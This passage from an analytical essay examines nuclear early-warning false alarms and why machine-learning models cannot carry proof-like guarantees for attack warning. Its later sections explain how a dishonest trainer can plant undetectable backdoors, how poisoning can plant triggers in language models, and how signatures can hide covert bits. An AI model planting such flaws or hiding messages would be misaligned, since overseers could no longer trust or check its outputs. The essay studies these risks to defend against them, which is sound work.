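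The Soviet Union had already made a similar mistake. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran training data without telling his superiors. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that an alarm about an attack from China reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

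The 1980 alarm began with a message that NORAD sent constantly to other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

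*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, lists three clues that revealed the error. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts had received different numbers. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending. When the fault recurred on 6 June, the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had by then changed the software to recognize the fault, but the change didn't identify it immediately, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo to President Carter.

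Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. The Soviets chose this angle to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up that night in a way that maximized the sunlight reflected from high clouds.

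The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the visual picture from the satellite didn't confirm a launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he doubted the new system. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the computer had reported hundreds of missiles. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) disagrees, because at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre and Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before launching. At most, they would have issued a preliminary command, which prepares the system to carry a launch order. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant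 colonel Petrov* (2020) finds that Petrov's interviews contradict one another on important points. The sceptical accounts are more convincing, although the surviving evidence is mostly memoirs and interviews.

### What a signature would have caught

In 1983 a signature on the satellite's data would have been valid, because the data came from the satellite. The light it measured was also real, but the software wrongly classified it as coming from missiles.

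Whether a signature would have exposed the error in 1980 depends on where it was added. NORAD's analysis computer had the correct number of missiles, zero. The faulty chip was in a multiplexer, the device that put the computer's results into messages. If the analysis computer had signed the zero, the other command posts would have rejected a message that said 200. If a later device had signed the finished message, the false number would have carried a valid signature.

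NORAD's repairs followed similar reasoning. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, a short value that the receiver recomputes to detect accidental changes. It uses no secret key, so a forger could compute it, but it is good at catching errors caused by a broken chip. The engineers also removed the missile counts from the line-check message and gave NORAD's staff a display of outgoing messages.

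Signatures might also have stopped the 1979 alarm if every sensor had signed its reports and the test software had used different keys. But the command posts mostly received NORAD's conclusions, such as a total of 2,200 missiles. NORAD's computer would have had to sign that total, because no single sensor could, and if test data had entered the computer as live data, the signed total would have been wrong.

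A warning can be false even when the sensors correctly detect a missile. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. The early path of one was consistent with a target in the United States, so American officers called a conference to assess the threat.

In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal for conferring with military leaders. Forden accepts this, but Podvig doubts it, partly because there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin only after the event.

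A signed notice would have helped the radar crew if it had reached them, but they would still have had to decide whether to believe Norway. The United States and Russia later planned a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data. Forden argues that the centre could not reassure Russia, because Russia would never expect the United States to pass on signs of an American attack. Signing the data would only prove that it came from the United States.

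### A sensor that two enemies can trust

The most thorough attempt to solve this problem was the buried test-ban sensor, whose design Gustavus Simmons worked on at Sandia National Laboratories. The sensor signs its data with a key that it generates after both sides have sealed the device. The host, the country where the sensor is buried, might replace the record of an explosion with one that shows no explosion. The monitor, the country that wants the data, might invent an explosion or use the sensor to spy.

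*Nuclear Command and Control* describes how the seismometers are physically protected. Workers put them in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. If anyone tries to dig out the tube, the seismometers are likely to record the vibrations. Inspectors can also arrive without notice.

The side that doesn't build the instruments may suspect hidden functions. Designers proposed that the builder make several units and let the other side's inspectors choose some to take apart. Suppose the builder makes ten and the inspectors dismantle nine, chosen at random. If one unit is rigged, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is the one installed underground. If two or more are rigged, the inspectors will certainly open at least one of them. This works only if the inspectors can recognize the rigging.

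Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* deals with data after the instrument has recorded it. Simmons links two or more authentication channels so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire. The data doesn't have to be secret from anyone, so the host can read everything that leaves the instrument, and an outside arbiter can check that the data is authentic.

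The paper calls this a "complete technical solution", but it assumes that the measuring system exists and that cheats can only forge, alter or resend its data. It doesn't try to prove that the instrument measured the right thing. That is reasonable for a buried seismometer, because it measures the movement of the ground around it, which is hard to fake without moving the ground.

The network that monitors the test ban secures its data and also checks the signals themselves. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network and look for sudden changes in the background. A large explosion shakes the ground at many stations, so one faked at a single station would look odd.

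A warning satellite is much harder to protect in this way. It is thousands of kilometres from the missiles it looks for, and light from the sun, clouds and fires also reaches its sensor. American satellites compare what they detect with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches, but Hart and Goldwater note that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar patterns. If engineers make the system less sensitive to avoid false alarms, it may miss a real missile.

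An opponent could also create misleading sources of heat without touching the satellite. Inspectors can't visit it in orbit, and its owner would be reluctant to let an enemy dismantle a spare. Officers have only minutes to interpret a warning, while seismologists can take their time. Even if nobody could have tampered with the satellite, its software could still have raised the false alarm of 1983.

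### Ten hidden bits

Signatures can also carry secret messages, as researchers discovered while working on another arms control plan. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, using trucks built so that observers couldn't tell which ones carried a missile. A Soviet first strike would have had to hit all 1,000 silos. But the Soviet Union would have wanted proof that there were no more than 100 missiles.

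The proposed solution was to put a Soviet sensor in each silo. The sensor would send one signed bit, meaning "full" or "empty", through an American monitoring station to Moscow. This would let the Soviet Union count the missiles, but it was not supposed to learn which silo each message came from. Ten extra bits in a message would be enough to identify its silo, because ten bits can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different numbers. If the Soviet Union knew which silos were full, its first strike would need to hit only 100 silos.

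Some signature methods leave room for those bits. In the Digital Signature Algorithm, the signer picks a new random number, k, for every signature, and part of the signature depends on it. As a toy version, let that part be

r = 2ᵏ mod 11.

If k is 1, r is 2. If k is 4, r is 5, the remainder when 16 is divided by 11. The sensor's designers could secretly agree that an even r means 0 and an odd r means 1. The sensor would then choose k according to the bit it had to send. Either choice gives a valid signature, and r would look random to the Americans.

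To hide ten bits, the sensor would try different values of k until ten agreed bits of r matched the silo number, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. Cryptographers call such a hidden route a subliminal channel. The usual remedy is a signature method with no random choice, such as basic RSA, so that each message has only one valid signature.

The missile plan never went ahead. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty relied on sampling instead, with one side naming perhaps 20 silos and the other opening them for satellites to see. If 100 of 1,000 silos were full, a random sample of 20 would contain two missiles on average. If the owner had hidden another 200 missiles in the field, the average would be six. Sampling gives less certainty than a count of every silo, but the inspecting side sees the silos for itself, so nobody has to trust a sensor package.

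### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, the rule that calls for a second sensor of a different physical kind to confirm a warning, helps catch mistaken sensor readings, which signatures can't detect. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but shouldn't cause one from a radar.

To calculate the value of a second sensor, suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Each sensor detects a real attack with probability 0.99 and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

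Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and one sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1 percent.

The sensor is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them.

Now suppose two independent sensors raise the alarm on the same day. Both would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. Both would give a false alarm on the same day with probability 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or once in 100 million days. The chance that a double alarm is real is

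98 / (98 + 1) ≈ 99 percent.

The second sensor has a small cost, since requiring both alarms means missing two attacks in 100 instead of one.

Suppose instead that both sensors report through the same computer, and that a fault in it produces a double false alarm on one day in 100,000. That adds 1,000 false double alarms over the 100 million days, and the chance that a double alarm is real becomes

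98 / (98 + 1 + 1,000) ≈ 9 percent.

A shared fault that causes only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms is enough to turn near certainty into a probable mistake.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm:

| Chance of attack that day | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms through a shared computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 percent | 49 percent | 0.1 percent |
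| 1 in a million | 1 percent | 99 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 percent | More than 99.99 percent | 99 percent |

An officer who thinks war is likely should take the same alarm much more seriously than one who doesn't. This is one reason false alarms are more dangerous in a crisis. Engineers can measure how often a sensor gives false alarms, but not the daily chance of a nuclear attack, because there is no record of such attacks to count.

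Petrov's reasoning fits this calculation. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, and he considered what one would look like. Suppose only one of the 99 detected attacks would begin with a handful of missiles, but half of the 10,000 false alarms would show a handful. The chance that an alarm showing a handful of missiles is real is then about 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 percent for all alarms.

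The illustrative rate of false alarms is low by the standards of Petrov's time. Hart and Goldwater report that American officers held 147 conferences from January 1979 to June 1980 about launches that might threaten North America. Four alarms reached the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. None was an attack, so false alarms reached that stage about once every 137 days. At that rate, and with a one in a million chance of attack, such an alarm would have about a 1 in 7,400 chance of being real. The comparison is rough because these alarms did not all come from a single sensor.

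### When two alarms have one cause

NORAD's computers were a shared component in both American alarms. In 1979 the test software simulated a complete attack, so someone who saw only the processed display could have thought that several sensors had detected it. In 1980 one multiplexer produced false reports of missiles launched from both submarines and land.

The command posts could catch these errors because some data reached them by another route. Satellites and the radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts. The radars that tracked intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, so the Strategic Air Command had to rely on NORAD for their data. After the 1980 alarms, the Strategic Air Command's duty officers had instructions under most conditions to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers.

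GAO testified in 1985 that the false reports had still not stopped and that computers at NORAD and other commands did not process data identically. Such differences can make alarms harder to compare, but they can also keep one software error from affecting every command post.

A second satellite is a weaker check than a radar because it is more likely to share the first satellite's errors. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently launched a new group of satellites to view the American missile fields from another angle, so that sunlight would not blind both groups at once. That removed one shared cause of false alarms. But an investigation had found that the software misread signals in difficult light. If both groups used the same software, they could still have shared other errors.

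The American warning system still relies on dual phenomenology, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public description doesn't show how much equipment or software the two kinds of sensor share before their data reaches the president's advisers, so outsiders can't tell whether the 99 percent or the 9 percent in the example is closer to the truth.

Even when officers have independent data, they may be slow to act on it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the alarm of 3 June 1980 from declassified documents. About three minutes after the first false display, NORAD reported that its sensors showed nothing. But 24 minutes after that display, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, even though everyone reportedly believed the data was wrong. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later, and the alert ended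 only after 33 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognized the error and took no irreversible step. They accepted that the officer had called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project finds this too generous and argues that officers gave too much weight to a screen that didn't match their own sensor data. Both views have merit, because nobody came close to launching a missile, but a real attack from submarines could have arrived before the officers finished dealing with the false alarm.

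The Soviet Union reduced its dependence on the warning by planning to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, which meant accepting heavy losses. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but thought those launchers could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia's published doctrine now allows a launch based on reliable data about incoming missiles, though Podvig doubts that this is the preferred option.

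## Can a machine-learning model carry the same kind of guarantee?

Engineers could train a machine-learning model on thousands of infrared recordings to tell rockets from sunlit clouds, and it might do better than the Soviet software that raised the alarm of 1983. But nobody knows how to give such a model a guarantee like the one for an authentication tag. A guarantee has four parts, and a model that recognizes attacks has trouble with all of them:

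| Part of the guarantee | One-time authentication tag | Model that recognizes attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Property | An accepted order comes from someone with the key | Nobody can write the rule that separates attacks from everything else |
| Adversary | A forger with unlimited computing power | Nature, and an enemy who can influence what the sensor sees |
| Assumptions | The key is random, secret and used once | Future data will resemble the training data |
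| Proof or bound | About a one in a million chance per forgery, by algebra | Test results for the conditions that the tests covered |

Researchers can prove more about models with narrower tasks, especially if a simple program can check each answer.

### The missing specification

The rule for a tag can be written in one line as "accept the order if the tag equals a·m + b mod p." A warning model should report an attack exactly when one is under way, but it receives only brightness values, and nobody knows how to state that rule in terms of them. If engineers could, they would program it directly instead of training a model on examples.

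No correct rule exists for some inputs. A decoy that gives off the same heat as a missile produces the same brightness values, so any program that uses only those values must give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

Researchers therefore often prove a substitute property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a yearly contest for programs that prove things about neural networks, the most common kind of machine-learning model. One set of problems concerns a filter for medical questions to a chatbot. The designers used another model to turn each question, and several rewordings of it, into points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew a box around those points. The task is to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same correct answer. Such a proof doesn't show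 that every question with the same meaning falls inside the box.

### What testing can support

Without a specification, engineers can still collect examples, ask people to label them and count the model's errors. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if a model completes n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

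| Failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |

The last two rates are the American limits for accidental nuclear detonations. If one trial failed, demonstrating a rate of one in a million would require about 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million.

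Factories can't make three million strong links for testing. Testers can easily run a model three million times, but finding enough real examples is difficult. At the rate American officers held conferences about possible launches in 1979 and 1980, collecting three million such events would take about 30,000 years. And there has never been a nuclear missile attack to record. Testers can measure a model's false alarms in peacetime, but they can measure missed attacks only with simulations, which may differ from a real attack in ways nobody has thought of.

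The trials also have to be independent. Three million frames from 300 satellite passes may count as little more than 300 trials if the light hardly changed during each pass, and 300 trials can't support a claim stronger than 1 failure in 100. If engineers retrain the model, they have to repeat the trials, because the old results came from a different program.

Leveson objects to this kind of calculation for software in general because it assumes that failures are random, and software doesn't fail randomly. A model that mistakes sunlight at a certain angle for a rocket will probably do so whenever that angle recurs. Despite this objection, the 3/n rule is valid if the test conditions are a random sample of the conditions in which the model will be used, but nobody can take such a sample from future wars.

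### Inputs chosen by an enemy

An enemy will also choose inputs deliberately. Suppose a model gives the wrong output for one input in a billion. Three million random tests would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including such an input, but an enemy who finds one can use it every time.

These inputs are often easy to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an attacker can usually make a network give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

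Small changes to an image can have a large effect on even a very simple model. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a missile if the total is above zero. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by one step of brightness, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by one step and lower all the others, so that every change pushes the total in the same direction and it moves by 100. Tests with random noise would therefore underestimate the effect of such an attack by a factor of about 100.

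Developers have tried many ways of training models to resist such attacks. Stronger attacks later defeated most of these defences, according to Cohen and colleagues.

### Certified robustness

Other researchers look for a certificate, which is a proof that changing a particular input by less than a certain amount cannot alter the model's answer. The leading method for large networks is randomized smoothing. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer.

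If an attacker alters the image slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how far the guarantee extends. With two possible answers, the result of the vote stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σ × z.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z is calculated from the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer. If that share is 97.7 percent, z is 2, because 97.7 percent of the values in a normal distribution are less than the mean plus two standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 1.

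The program measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding up the squares and taking the square root. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

The theorem assumes nothing about the model, so it works for a network of any size. But the program has to estimate the winner's share from a sample, which leaves a small chance, which the user sets in advance, that the certificate is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies agree and the user accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the true share could still be as low as 99.93 percent. That makes z about 3.2 and the radius 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Using ten times as many copies raises the radius only to 1.9.

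Processing the extra copies takes a long time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 images, with up to 100,000 copies of each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, although several processors can share the work. Officers judging a warning may have only a few minutes in total.

Another approach is to design the network so that its output never changes by more than its input does. If the score is 0.8 above the point at which the answer changes, an attacker must change the input by at least 0.8 to change the answer. This certificate holds with certainty and takes a single run of the model to compute. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended the method to networks with one to two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

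The usual test for large networks is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table includes a result from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), in which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues improved an existing form of smoothing that uses a second model to remove most of the noise before classification. They trained the classifier on images that the second model's errors had made especially hard to classify.

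| Work | Type of certificate | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Small chance of error | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | Small chance of error | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Certain | 41% | 22% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the true rate could be nine points above or below the measured 64 percent. The improvement since 2019 is still large, but about a third of the images lack a correct, certified answer, and at radius 3 only 29 percent have one.

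Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate shows an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that always answered "no attack" would get a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get one, and an attacker who sees the certificates learns which images are not worth attacking. The usual certificates are unlikely to cover changes such as rotating the image.

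The sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm was more than a small change to a picture of an empty sky. A certificate for the sunlit picture would only have guaranteed that the software kept giving the same false alarm if that picture changed slightly.

### Proofs about small networks

Verification tools can prove any property that engineers can write as limits on a network's inputs and outputs. For example, a network might take two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y and replaces a negative result with 0. A second neuron does the same with y − x, and the network adds the two results to get its output.

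Suppose a tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. It first finds that each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the limit, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is smaller, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is again at most 1, so it never exceeds 1.5 in either case.

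Each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Good tools find ranges precise enough to avoid most of the splitting into cases.

ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, is a standard test for methods of proving properties of neural networks. The networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. Because the inputs have a clear physical meaning, engineers could write down ten properties to prove. The first attempts at proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

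Thirteen tools competed in 2026 on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in another 1,182, leaving about 6 percent unsettled. The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 24 sets of main-track problems, up from 8 teams and 16 sets in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A group at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's AI coding program to build the second-place tool in two months.

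Most of the networks had between a few thousand and a few million parameters, and the largest had 138 million. For one set of problems, the designers cut the vision transformer, a common type of image model, down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The reduced versions classify only about 60 percent of images correctly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most formal methods work only on models much smaller than those in practical use.

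Eight of the 13 tools also made mistakes, either giving a wrong answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such mistake, and a new tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organizers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. In the long term, they want to require a proof whenever a tool concludes that a property holds.

Rounding is another problem. Many tools calculate with exact numbers, but computers round them, so a result very close to a limit can depend on the software and hardware. Before relying on a proof, an engineer has to know that it covers the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network.

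### Flaws that no test can find

All these methods assume that the people who trained the model were honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden flaw that no efficient test will find. With a secret key, the trainer can alter any input slightly to get the answer they want. The model looks and performs like an honestly trained one to anyone without the key.

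One version of the theorem applies to testers who can run the model but can't look inside. It covers every type of model and requires only that one-way functions exist. Another version applies even if the tester can see all the parameters and training data, but it covers only certain simple networks and assumes that particular mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are hard to solve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies hiding backdoors in deep networks without relying on limits to the tester's computing power.

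The theorem also implies that no efficient program can validly certify the honest versions of any type of model in which a trainer can hide a flaw this well. A valid method would never certify a flawed model, because a slight change to the input can alter its answers. An efficient program that certified the honest models could therefore tell them apart from the flawed ones, which the theorem rules out.

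Later work has found ways to limit the damage. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it, if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is always the input multiplied by some unknown number. To get the answer for a suspicious input, a user can add a large random number to it, run the model on the sum and on the random number alone, and subtract the second result from the first. The model never receives the suspicious input itself, so that input can't trigger the flaw. The correct answers for infrared images of rockets have no known structure of this kind.

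An enemy who doesn't control the training may still be able to slip falsely labelled examples into the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a flaw planted only through labels can't have the same protection. If training can teach the model the secret rule that triggers the flaw, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no planted flaw was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't apply to a supplier who controls the whole training process.

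A government that buys a model therefore can't rely on testing it after delivery. It could train the model itself, or require the supplier to prove that it followed an agreed procedure. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, such a proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. It is also harder to arrange if the buyer depends on the supplier's expertise.

### The debate over provably safe AI

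Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI with human-level abilities or better. They expect AI to do much of this work, writing proofs and turning what a network has learned into ordinary code that a checker can verify.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model.

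Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that how well it applies to the physical world depends on how accurately people can model that world and measure its starting conditions. Dickson doubts that they can do this well enough for the most worrying threats, which involve very complicated systems such as the human body. Leveson, who wants AI kept out of nuclear command, does not expect even new methods of analysis to make AI trustworthy in the foreseeable future.

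Since then, AI has learned to write millions of lines of proof at low cost, much as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. But easier proofs don't make the model of the world more accurate. In one set of competition problems, the task is to prove that a neural network keeps a small drone stable. The designers simplified the task by replacing the equations of flight with a second neural network trained to imitate them. A successful proof therefore applies to the second network, and someone still has to show that a real drone behaves the same way.

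Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to its model of the world, so the main disagreement is about how good such models can become. Dickson has the stronger case on attack warning, because the model would have to cover clouds, sunlight, every type of rocket and any decoy an enemy might invent. The enemy would also have a strong reason to try something the model left out.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

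Proof is much more useful when a simple program can check each answer. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the prime factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to check, regardless of how the model found them or who trained it.

Power grids are a more realistic example. Operators have to choose settings that meet demand without overloading the lines, and a model can predict good settings quickly. In the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, the settings must balance power at each junction and keep lines, generators and voltages within their limits. These requirements are all formulas, so an ordinary program could check every prediction before anyone used it.

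Such a checker can be short enough for engineers to verify formally, as researchers did with the seL4 kernel. Once verified, it protects against both accidental errors in the model and planted flaws. It can block every bad answer but can't ensure that the model always finds a good one, so designers need a fallback, such as a slower conventional method.

A checker can also limit a model's actions over time. Suppose a model controls the valve that fills a tank, the water must stay below 10 metres, and an open valve adds at most 1 metre per minute. Each minute, a small program checks the level and lets the model open the valve only if the level is 8 metres or less. If the tank starts at or below 9 metres, the level cannot rise above 9, whatever the model does. The proof assumes that the level sensor and the valve work.

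Some networks in the competition come with a similar proof. A "safety certificate" marks some states of a machine as safe, and the tool has to prove that the machine always moves from one marked state to another. The tasks have only two to six variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

No program can check a warning of attack in this way. Data from a second type of sensor can raise or lower the probability that the warning is true, but the only conclusive test is to wait and see whether the missiles arrive.

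## Where can machine learning be used, and what can confine it there?

A machine-learning model that nobody can prove correct may still be useful in a nuclear command system, as long as its output can't become an order by itself. The Pentagon and its contractors are working on models that sort warning data and help defend networks, while American policy requires people to carry out any decision to launch. The order path is everything an order passes through between the leader and the weapon. Engineers can keep a model out of that path by giving it no keys and connecting it only through one-way gateways. But these measures can't stop an officer with valid keys from acting on a model's bad advice.

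| Step | Use of machine learning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Removing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 |
| Warning | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Official request in September 2026, with no mention of nuclear warning |
| Warning | Spotting faulty sensors | Proposal by outside analysts |
| Planning | Finding targets and planning strikes | Reported in conventional war, conjecture for nuclear plans |
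| Briefing leaders | Speeding up human decisions | Official aim, with no system named |
| Network defence | Protecting nuclear command networks | Reported by outside experts, without details |
| Checking orders | No public report of any | US policy says AI should not compromise this step |
| Releasing weapons | No public report of any | US policy requires human action |

### Sorting warnings

American early-warning systems already partly automate the detection and tracking of missiles, but people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways a machine-learning model could help them. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. A model could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches,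 or detect odd readings from a broken sensor.

Even a good filter would leave mostly false alarms. In the earlier example, a single sensor produced 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a model removes nine out of ten false alarms but also discards one real alarm in a hundred. About 98 real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so the chance that a given alarm is real rises from 1 percent to 9 percent. An officer still could not treat the remaining alarms as confirmed, and the filter would have hidden one real attack. A safer model would label doubtful alarms and leave them on the screen.

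Some of these jobs don't need machine learning. A faulty chip caused the American alarms of June 1980, and an ordinary program could have caught the error by comparing NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensors' reports. Machine learning is more useful where nobody can write down the rule, but in those cases the model can't be proven right. One example is recognizing sunlit clouds like those that Soviet software mistook for missile launches in 1983.

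The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. Its request to companies, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026 and requires new data to reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as a missile defence project. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so nuclear officers could also see the results.

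DIU also asks for a confidence score with each result, and such scores are easy to misread. Suppose engineers calibrate the scores on examples, half of which were real attacks. A score of 99 percent then means that the data is 99 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a false alarm. If only one in a million of the events the system scores is an attack, an event with that score has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

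### Planning and briefing

Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is focusing its AI work on military planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran.

Machine learning has reduced the staff needed for targeting in conventional war, which explains the interest in using it for nuclear planning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000 support staff. It is not publicly known whether nuclear planners use anything similar. They would have time to check a model's work, because they write the president's options long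 before a crisis.

A briefing during an attack would leave far less time. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. He did not name a specific system in that statement.

AI could also reach nuclear officers through shared networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across all the armed services. AI is meant to organize the incoming information, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and control. A model the military bought for conventional war could therefore shape a nuclear briefing even if no one had decided to put AI into nuclear command.

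### Defending networks and checking orders

Scharre and Depp mention that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. A model that only raises an alarm about suspicious traffic can do little harm. If it can also block traffic, it may block a genuine order, and if the same model filters every route, one mistake could stop every copy of that order. Operators could avoid this by sending the model a duplicate of the traffic through a one-way gateway. The model could then detect intruders but couldn't block or alter the messages, so people or simpler programs would have to stop an attack.

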